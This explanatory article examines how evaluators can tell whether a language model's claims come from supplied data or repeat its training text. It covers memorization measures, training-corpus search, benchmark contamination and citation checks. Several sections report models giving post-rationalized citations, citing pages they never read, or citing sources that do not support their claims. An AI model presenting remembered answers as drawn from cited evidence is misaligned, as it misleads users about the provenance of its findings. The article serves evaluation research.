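# How to tell whether an AI model's claim rests on evidence or repeats its training text

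## What is the difference between repeating a consensus and concluding from evidence?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from enormous collections of it. When a model makes a true statement, it may have worked the statement out from evidence that a user supplied, or it may have repeated something that appeared many times in its training text. The difference matters because scientists and companies now give these models data and ask for findings. Evaluators, the people who test models, have devised several ways to detect it.

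For example, a biologist might upload a file of gene activity in thousands of individual blood cells and ask which gene distinguishes the B cells, the immune cells that produce antibodies. The model answers CD19 and adds a paragraph about expression levels. The answer is correct, but it is also in immunology textbooks, so the biologist can't tell from the response whether the model compared the cells in the file or repeated its training text.

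*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports results for agents (models that run code and use tools on their own) built on Anthropic's Claude. The agents answered 95% of questions about single-cell data correctly, and still answered 83% correctly when given no data. Most of the right answers were therefore available without opening a file, so a high score alone doesn't show that the agents analyzed the data, though they may have used the files when they had them. A correct answer is grounded in evidence only if it changes appropriately when someone removes or reverses the data.

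### Where an answer can come from

As a model processes its training text, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions of what comes next. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation of how language continues in a given context, as opposed to a table of stored completions. Further training on sample answers and human ratings then alters the same weights. After that the weights stay fixed, so the model doesn't keep learning from its conversations. What it can state from the weights alone, without being given a document or data, is called its parametric memory ("parameter" is another word for weight).

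A model's memory of its training text ends at the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data. Outsiders usually know this date only approximately. Any later information has to reach the model through its context, which includes the question, any attached file, the conversation so far, and any documents the surrounding software has looked up, a process usually called retrieval.

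*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the two sources of knowledge into a pair of formulas. From memory alone, the chance of a given answer is just P(answer | question), as the weights determine it. With retrieval it becomes a weighted sum over the documents d that a search might return:

P(answer | question, with retrieval) = Σ P(answer | question, d) × P(search returns d | question)

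A model uses the same weights whether it repeats a consensus or concludes from evidence. Suppose it leans so heavily towards one answer that the answer's probability is the same with any document as with none. Averaging that probability over the documents, weighted by their search probabilities, still gives P(answer | question), because the weights add up to 1. The documents have then made no difference, so attaching a file makes it possible for a model to use it but doesn't ensure that it will.

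### Copying, absorbing and working things out

A model can repeat a consensus without copying anyone's sentence. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "memorization" for reproducing a passage almost word for word, an ability that tends to break down when the wording of the question changes. The paper separates this from associations that survive a paraphrase but involve no chain of steps. It calls these "comprehension", though the word overstates what they involve. One example is a quiz question about a man who wants to go where the people are, which a model can get right just by linking "people" to the option "populated areas".

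A model's weights can store scientific claims as associations of this kind. Thousands of pages contain the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, each in different words, and a model can state it without being able to recite any of them. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Dante" and "Florence", which appear together so often that a model may connect them without understanding why. A memorized consensus is a claim that a model makes because its training text repeated it, whether or not the claim is true and whether or not the model memorized any one sentence word for word.

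A model working from memory can also do more than repeat its training text. *AInstein* (2025) tested this with 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One model reduced each abstract to a problem statement without the solution, and another proposed a solution from its weights alone. The second model succeeded more than 70% of the time but matched the published solution in at most 19% of cases. The paper interprets this as problem-solving rather than recall. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a proposal that differs from one paper's method may still come from another paper. But the result makes it hard to equate answering from memory with copying. And as Nwadike and colleagues stress, a correct final answer doesn't show which process produced it.

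### Truth, support and provenance

Whether the CD19 answer is true, whether a source supports it, and what produced it are three questions that are easy to confuse. A source supports the answer if the claim follows from what the source says. The third question is about provenance, meaning whether the answer came from memory, a supplied source, or an analysis. Knowing whether the answer is true or supported isn't enough to show where it came from.

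If a technician swapped two labels in the biologist's file, so that the B cells appeared under another name, the file would support a false claim. A model that analysed the file carefully would then give a wrong answer based on evidence, while a model that never opened it would be right. A model might also produce a claim from memory and then find a real paper that supports it, which is called a post-rationalized citation. The claim is true and the paper supports it, but the citation gives the false impression that the paper led the model to the claim. A model can therefore pass both an answer key, which tests whether the claim is true, and a citation check, which tests whether the source supports it, without having used any data.

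### Why a remembered answer is still worth something

A model that repeats the textbook view from memory will still often be right, since textbooks repeat claims largely because people once checked them. Philosophers discuss this kind of evidence as testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learning that a reliable inquirer believes something gives you a reason to believe it too. A memorized consensus is an indirect form of testimony, passed on through the training text.

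Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, shows how to measure how strongly an expert's verdict supports a claim by treating the verdict like a medical marker. A high reading on a prostate-cancer blood test is evidence of cancer because such readings are more common in men who have the disease than in men who don't. Similarly, if an expert says yes to 80% of the true claims she considers and 20% of the false ones, her yes is four times as likely when the claim is true, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4.

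Even when testimony is accurate, your reason to believe it can depend on how the speaker arrived at it. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions may still be accurate, but you have lost your reason to believe them. The biologist with the data file likewise wanted someone to look at the data.

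When sources repeat a claim without anyone checking the evidence, a reader loses independent confirmation. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the loss. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. If the odds start at 1 to 1, one source with a ratio of 4 makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second, equally good, independent source makes them 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second source merely copied the first, it would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%.

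The table adds a case where the claim starts with only a 10% chance of being true. It also adds a source that begins by copying the first source's answer but catches half of its mistakes and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

| What the reader has heard | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 31% |
| A second, independent source agrees | 94% | 64% |
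| A second source agrees, having copied | 80% | 31% |
| A second source agrees, having copied and checked | 89% | 47% |

Suppose the first source is the published literature and the second is a model's "analysis" of new data. A reader who mistakes a repeated consensus for a new result gives the claim a 94% probability when the evidence supports only 80%. The mistake does more harm with the unlikely claim, because the reader goes from thinking it probably false to thinking it probably true. Unlikely claims are often the ones people most want new research to settle.

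The philosopher Thomas Kelly raised a related worry about human opinion. If a belief rests on a body of evidence, counting both the belief and the evidence counts the evidence twice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as double-counting. Critics reply that a competent assessment adds something new, as when a forensic expert examines the evidence and concludes that the defendant is guilty. This reply supports treating a model's claim as additional evidence if the model examined the data, but gives little reason to do so if the model recited literature the reader had already read.

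### Do dependent believers ever count?

Goldman argued that a layperson should not simply side with the larger group when experts disagree. He described a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence to the guru's word, just as a rumour is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it after hearing it from the same source as the third.

The argument behind the examples is short. Let X and Y both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief equals the ratio for X alone, multiplied by this:

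P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A blind follower always agrees with X, so both terms are 1 and Y's belief adds no evidence for H. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is 40% whether H is true or false. The terms still cancel, and Y is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. To add weight, Y must be more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y can do that by reaching the belief independently, such as through an experiment, or by checking X's reasons critically enough to have caught a mistake.

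Agreement can add little evidence even when nobody copies anyone else. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people, who may never have met, determining a chicken's sex by the same method, which is 90% reliable and which they never misapply. Their unanimous verdict still deserves only 90% confidence, because anyone who knew one verdict could have predicted the rest. Something similar should hold for language models. Ten runs of one model, or several models trained on much the same web pages, can agree without providing much more evidence than a single answer would.

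David Coady thinks Goldman's principle is false as a general rule. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he grants that going by how many people hold a view is often a bad idea, but he rejects the formal argument against it and offers a qualified defence of the practice. Alves and Posselt, in *DESACORDO E DEFERÊNCIA A ESPECIALISTAS*, describe one of his counterexamples. Sensible people who repeat a weather forecaster's prediction may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. In that case, their deference is some evidence that the forecaster is worth listening to.

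Jennifer Lackey reached a similar conclusion in 2013 by distinguishing two kinds of reliance. A person who relies autonomously on a source assesses how reliable it is, watches for reasons to doubt it and compares the claim with what she already believes. Her agreement can carry weight even if her belief rests entirely on that source. Agreement from someone who merely parrots an expert carries no weight, but on Lackey's account that person doesn't form beliefs rationally and so isn't the expert's peer.

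Barnett's reply explains why both sides sound plausible. If you don't know how the follower's vetting of the source turned out, her agreement is new evidence that it went well. If you already know that she vetted the source and approved, you could have predicted her agreement, so it adds nothing to the evidence you have from the vetting.

A language model is fairly similar to the guru's followers, since its agreement with the textbooks it was trained on is predictable. It could still earn some of the credit that Coady and Lackey have in mind if training had taught it to favour reliable text over merely common text. To test this, one could collect questions on which popular belief is wrong and count how often the model repeats the popular answer. A model that rarely did so would be decent at judging sources, but its remembered answers still wouldn't count as a new examination of the data.

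### Where a remembered consensus is weakest

A model that repeats a consensus can be wrong because the consensus is outdated or mistaken. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until work in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes most of them. A model trained on the medical literature of 1980 would have given the older explanation, fluently and with many references. Corrections are published later than the claims they correct and are at first outnumbered by them, and counting pages doesn't reveal how many repeat the same few original claims.

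A contested question may have no consensus to repeat, though a model can easily write as if it did. Lackey (2018) points out in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that where people disagree widely, as they do in morality, religion and politics, they often also disagree about who the experts are. There is then no neutral way to identify the reliable side. A model's answer may depend on which side wrote more, or on which answers human raters preferred in later training, and neither has much to do with who is right.

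A model has no consensus to repeat about results newer than its training text. Lin fairly objects to publishers' policies that treat the training cutoff as the limit of what a system can know, since a deployed system may retrieve newer material. But retrieved papers and attached files help only if the model uses them, and a remembered answer does the most harm when a new finding contradicts the textbook. For example, some B-cell leukaemias lose CD19 after a treatment that targets it. A model that answered from memory about such a patient could say the cells carry CD19 when the patient's file shows they don't, and it would sound as confident as it does when the textbook is right.

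## Can a claim be traced back to the text a model was trained on?

The makers of a few language models have published the training text, so anyone who suspects that the CD19 answer came from a textbook can search for the sentence. A match does not prove that the model repeated the textbook. Models can also produce sentences that were not in their training text, and even if the sentence was there, the model may have taken its answer from the data file. How strongly a match suggests copying depends partly on how repetition in the training text affects a model's answers.

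### How repetition becomes a confident answer

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next.

Suppose 100 training passages begin "The main cause of stomach ulcers is", and 80 of them continue with "stress" and 20 with "bacteria". If the model gives "stress" a probability of p and "bacteria" a probability of 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. But software that always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) will answer "stress" every time, even though 20 of the passages continue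 with "bacteria".

According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Chang and colleagues added fictional facts to a model's training text at intervals in 2024 and found that the model's knowledge of them grew a little with each exposure and then faded. The paper also cites an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li raised a model's recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6% by adding paraphrases. Textbook facts, which many pages state in different words, should therefore be among the easiest for a model to retain.

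In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues showed that a model's accuracy on trivia questions depended on how many relevant documents its training data contained. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern that year using the popularity of the person or thing in the question. Those models are now old, and larger ones need fewer examples. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) tested models on hospital abbreviations. Accuracy rose with the number of training documents that explained an abbreviation, but larger models did better on rare ones.

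Almost every model misinterpreted some abbreviations because they were too rare in training text. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) appears 10,766 times in one set of hospital discharge notes, but the researchers estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a large open training corpus, explain it. Every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong.

*LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through a training run and found that the number of mentions alone didn't determine which facts the model learned or forgot. The timing of a fact's first appearance in training may also matter.

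### When the training text disagrees with itself

Jia and colleagues also examined 12 disputed medical claims and estimated how many training documents supported each one. About 46,000 documents in Dolma supported the claim that vaccines cause autism, but they made up only 31% of the documents that took a side. For the claim that magnets relieve arthritis, 330 documents were supportive, which was 66% of those that took a side. The magnet claim and the claim that fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer had majority support in all three corpora, and none of the three models with searchable training data denied either one. Across the 12 claims, the share of supporting documents tracked the models' endorsements better than the raw number did. Twelve claims is a small sample, but the result suggests that debunking a claim online affects what models later say about it.

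Web pages differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of how often a claim appears. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to all possible wrong ones combined.

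When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When a single false rule produced the errors, it gave the correct solution 49%, and models with up to 3 billion parameters also stayed close to half. Frequency then decided the matter. Once the false rule's solutions outnumbered the correct ones by three to two, models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at four to one they did so in 90%. (One false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, did lose some ground to the truth.)

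Random errors also divide their probability among many wrong solutions. If half the training solutions are correct and the rest are split equally among ten wrong forms, a model that matches these frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%, so greedy decoding picks the correct one. The errors in a mistaken consensus agree with each other, so their probability isn't divided this way. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text.

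It would help if models learned to discount unreliable sources, but earlier studies disagreed on whether they do. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents, some of which stated, for example, that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model typically began to adopt such claims after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Rewriting the documents to cite famous institutions, fictional ones or none at all made no clear difference. Plausibility mattered more, and blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were harder to implant.

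The invented documents all agreed with one another, so they included no conflicts between good and bad sources from which the model could learn which kind was usually right. The result therefore doesn't quite show that models ignore credibility.

Models do respond to credibility when the sources are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave them conflicting tables, for instance one from a civil registry and others from social media users. The models tended to favour the more credible source, but showing the same user's table twice made them more likely to favour that table, even though a copy adds no evidence by the calculation in the previous section. Telling them to consider credibility and repetition reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

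A model can repeat an old consensus without being able to identify it as old. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 questions on which the medical consensus had shifted, and all eight models tested relied on outdated knowledge. Models also don't seem to keep an orderly record of the older view. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy fell sharply when they were asked what a guideline from a particular past year had recommended.

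### Searching the training text

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts phrases of any length in a trillion tokens of text. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. The positions where "B cells express CD19" starts are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and last.

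The same counts give a crude prediction of the next token, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out as a formula. The program looks for the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus and computes:

P(next token) = count(that stretch followed by the token) ÷ count(that stretch)

If the last eight words occur 40 times in the corpus and "antibodies" follows them 30 times, the predicted probability of "antibodies" is 75%. Lookups are fast, but building and storing an index of the whole corpus takes a lot of computation and storage. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a more compact index, the FM-index, to search text at the scale of the internet.

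*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to the output of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't begin or end in the middle of a word, run across a full stop, or sit inside a longer match. The user sees where the wording occurs, which helps catch a recited paragraph, but short stock phrases will match almost anywhere.

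A looser search counts how often two terms appear near each other, whatever the wording. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) audited 700 sentences this way. It found that 81% of the sentences whose terms co-occurred at least 20 times in the corpus were correct, compared with 24% of those whose terms never co-occurred. A claim may therefore be true even if its terms never appear near each other in the corpus.

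In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined each token of a model's written reasoning. They checked whether the ranking of the model's 20 most probable candidates matched how often each one followed the immediately preceding words in the corpus. In one example, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that "pitanga" was "appearing 5 times". The correlation between the two rankings at the "5" was 0.81, which suggests that the model produced a common phrase instead of counting. The researchers attributed up to 67% of wrong tokens to this reliance on common phrases. This is only a correlation, though, and a model that had counted correctly might also have written a common number.

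All of these searches require access to the training corpus. Li and colleagues knew of only two model families, OLMo and Pythia, whose training data was fully open and indexed. Most leading models come from companies that don't publish their training data, which is one reason people have called for opening the data behind AI discoveries.

### Memorized or merely predictable?

Even when the training corpus is open, a match between it and a model's output may be weak evidence of memorization, because a good model can finish many sentences it has never seen. An earlier method searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a given quotation, and treated success as proof of memorization. It worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same method can make Llama 2,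 a model from 2023, produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which the model could not have memorized.

To separate memorization from predictability, they compare how readily a model produces passages from its training data with how readily it produces similar passages that it can't have seen. The result for the unseen passages shows how much predictability alone can explain, so only a higher result for the training passages counts as evidence of memorization.

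The main experiment used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after it. It tested whether the model, given the first 50 tokens of a passage, would reproduce the next 10 exactly under greedy decoding. The model did so for 7.54% of the seen passages. The baseline rate, from the unseen passages, was 1.84%, about a quarter as high.

The model completed about 377 of the 5,000 seen passages. Predictability alone would account for about 92 of them, which leaves about 285, or 5.7% of the seen passages, as evidence of memorization. A study that tested only seen passages would have reported all 377 as memorized. The comparison corrects the rate but doesn't show which 92 passages to remove.

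Longer endings are much harder to guess because the probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token 90%, it has a 35% chance of producing 10 in a row but a 0.5% chance of producing 50. With 50-token endings, OLMo 2 reproduced 0.74% of the seen passages against a baseline of 0.04%. That baseline came from a single passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

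To judge a single passage, the researchers use its exact probability and ask how many unseen passages score at least as high:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score as high or higher) ÷ (1 + number of unseen passages)

Suppose there are 99 unseen passages and two of them score at least as high as the passage in question. The p-value is 3 ÷ 100, or 3%. An evaluator would call the passage memorized if they accept a 5% rate of false alarms, but not if they accept only 1%. With 99 comparisons the p-value can't fall below 1%, so a stricter test needs more unseen passages. The false-alarm rate also depends on how well the unseen passages match the one being tested. If they are harder to predict for some other reason, such as an unfamiliar subject, the test will label too many passages memorized.

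The researchers adapted the method to whole books by pairing each one with a later book by the same author. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost none of another novel, *Killer Instinct*. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, so failing to get a model to recite a text is poor evidence that the text had no effect on the model.

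### Paraphrases escape the search

The matched comparison and exact search both deal with wording, so they miss claims that a model absorbed from paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much exact search misses by looking for benchmark questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. They counted a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve the problem in it would be enough to solve the test question, however different the wording. One test question was to write a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written program that does the same thing.

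The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and had another AI model judge the closest pairs. Embedding 260 gigabytes of text took two days on eight high-end graphics processors. This covered all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage. They still found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They also tried the filters that AI companies have described using to remove test questions from training data, but no filter on its own caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

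They then measured how much these duplicates help on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems. They trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four paraphrases of every question in half of the benchmark. On the other half, which the models had not seen in any form, accuracy was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than in models trained without the paraphrases. Training text can therefore raise a score even on questions that it doesn't contain or paraphrase.

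These results call for some caution. The researchers estimated the rate of four in 10,000 from MBPP, and found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Olmo 3's gain came partly from the comparison model getting worse during training. Paraphrases didn't help on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Paraphrases of MBPP problems also improved results on a separate programming benchmark, which looks more like learning to program than learning the test.

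### Did the text cause the answer?

Finding a passage in the corpus shows that a model could have learned the claim from it. Showing that the passage contributed to the answer requires knowing how the model would have answered without training on it. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. They combine how a passage changes the weights with how that change affects the answer's probability, and produce a ranked list of passages. This takes a lot of computation because it must be repeated for every candidate passage across billions of weights.

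Influence estimates also work poorly when a model has memorized a claim that many pages repeat. If 10,000 pages state that B cells carry CD19, removing any one of them barely changes the model's answer, so each page gets a score near zero even though together they produced the answer. To measure their combined influence, an evaluator would have to remove all 10,000 pages and their paraphrases, which again requires finding them.

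Retraining the model without a text gives a more direct answer but takes much more computation. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with strings from artificial languages whose rules they controlled. They count a string as memorized when the model predicts it better than it ever could have by learning the language from other strings. If the model's lowest prediction penalty without the string is 2.0 and its penalty after training on the string is 1.5, the memorization score is (2.0 − 1.5) ÷ 2.0, or 25%.

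The researchers compared this measure with two others on the same training runs, using three strings that differed in how often they appeared. The usual measure counts a string as memorized when its penalty falls below a fixed threshold. By that standard, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The new measure reversed the order, and so did an older one that compares models trained with and without the string at the same point in training. A frequent string follows patterns that many other strings share, so the model can predict it fairly well without having seen it, and less of its accuracy on that string comes from memorization.

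The order varied between languages, but the measures also disagreed on English, German and three other natural languages. Readers therefore can't learn much from a report that a model "memorized" a text unless they know which measure was used.

Even the best of these measures wouldn't answer the biologist's question. A search of an open corpus would find many pages linking CD19 to B cells, and retraining might show that the model needed those pages to answer from memory. But the biologist's file also pointed to CD19, and neither result would show whether the model opened the file, because the training text is the same either way.

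## Does a citation show where a claim came from?

Anyone can open a cited link, even though few outsiders can search a model's training text. If the CD19 answer had cited an immunology paper, the biologist could have checked whether the paper supported it. Evaluators now do this kind of check as a standard procedure. It is good at catching false references and unsupported claims, but it can't show whether the model used the cited paper to produce its answer.

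### Checking an answer claim by claim

An evaluator splits the answer into separate claims and retrieves a passage for each one, either from the cited page or by searching. A language model usually judges whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. For example, "B cells express CD19 and CD20" entails "B cells express CD19" but not "only B cells express CD19". The evaluator then reports the share of claims that pass.

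Rashkin and colleagues defined the underlying standard, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, applied a similar standard to answers with citations in the text. FActScore, also from 2023, split biographies into short facts and checked each against Wikipedia. In 2024, SAFE did the same with Google searches.

Newer benchmarks check "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a language model lists each statement with its cited URL, merges duplicates and judges whether the page supports the statement. *ResearcherBench* (2025) reports the share of cited claims that their sources support and the share of all claims that have a citation. Suppose a report makes 100 claims and cites sources for 60 of them, and the sources support 54 of those. Then the sources support 90% of the cited claims but only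 54% of all the claims.

These checks find many errors. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. More searching lowered the supported share, which fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

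The exact percentages depend on the procedure. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and counted a claim as failed if the judge was uncertain. Both choices probably lower the scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports 78% to 94% for systems on DeepResearch Bench. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that checking one citation at a time also fails some claims that combine several sources.

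People find these judgements hard too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields, including some hidden test claims whose status was already known. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI agents that disagreed with the current verdicts.

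A cited page can also support a claim that is no longer true. In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026). The model searched once, opened no pages and said yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. To catch such errors, Huang and colleagues check claims against the wider literature as well as the cited page. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet checks every link between a claim, its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

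*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing where a claim came from, by comparing each sentence with the material given to the agent that wrote it. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the agent that assembles the report, and in about 31% of those errors, the agent's material didn't fully support the sentence. But a claim written from memory still passes this test if the material also contains it.

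### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024; RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the model also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Some benchmarks, including ResearcherBench, use "faithfulness" to mean only that the document supports the statement.

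Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The text is the same whether the model took the answer from the page or remembered it from training and added the citation afterwards. The second kind of citation is called post-rationalized, and systems that write the answer first and then look for sources produce it by design.

The definition suggests two tests. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or get the answer some other way. If someone adds irrelevant text to the context, the citation should stay the same.

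Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases from the model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. People often report the 57% figure as the rate of post-rationalization, but it comes from a condition designed to make such citations likely, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary use.

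In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

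They also added a control, which the original test lacked:

effect of the added words = P(model cites the passage with the words) − P(model cites it without them)

The control matters most when the answer already cited the altered passage for a different sentence. Without the added words, the model cited such passages in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. With the added words, it cited them somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, so this high rate doesn't show that the words attracted citations. In the main version of the test, the researchers used passages that the answer hadn't cited for the claim, so the control rate was zero.

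In that version, 14.8%, 14.0% and 9.1% of citations moved to the altered passage on the three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 2.9% moved on a fourth set, based on web text.

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages, so the agents might behave differently when they search for themselves.

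Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the plot summary, a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read Ledger's name in the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

### Changing the date in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used the other test, which gives more direct evidence about memory. They gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, then looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. They discarded answers that gave neither number and questions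 that contained the original number.

For example, researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages they gave Qwen2.5-7B. The model still answered with the correct date, 1037, and cited two of the passages. But when they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. The model based its false iPhone answer on the passages, but its correct Seljuk answer came from memory.

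The test covered six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 800 questions for each. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory.

| Model | Claims classified | From memory | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 100% |
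| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited sources about as often for claims from memory as for claims from the passages, so a citation doesn't help distinguish the two. Within the Qwen family, the rate tended to rise with size, perhaps because larger models remember more. But Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model with almost twice as many parameters.

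The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. The table uses shifts of 18 to 40 years. With shifts of 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, and with shifts of 120 to 200 years it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Part of this increase is reasonable, since a model should doubt a passage that puts a modern event in the wrong century.

Qwen2.5-14B's answers often included such doubts. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, its answer repeated the date but included a warning that it might be an error. About a quarter of its answers gave the false value, stated the true one and objected to the source. The researchers count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%.

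An earlier version of the experiment overstated the rates because the researchers had replaced dates in the text of the passages but not in their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the date as 2029 in its text, but the model could still read the correct year in the title. This is an example of leakage, in which the model receives information about the answer that the test should have withheld. The researchers found the mistake when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them for this reason. Correcting it lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%, and for Llama-3.1-8B from 22.3% to 15.7%.

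Even the corrected test only shows which source the model follows when its memory and the passages disagree. They usually agree, and in those cases both may contribute to the answer.

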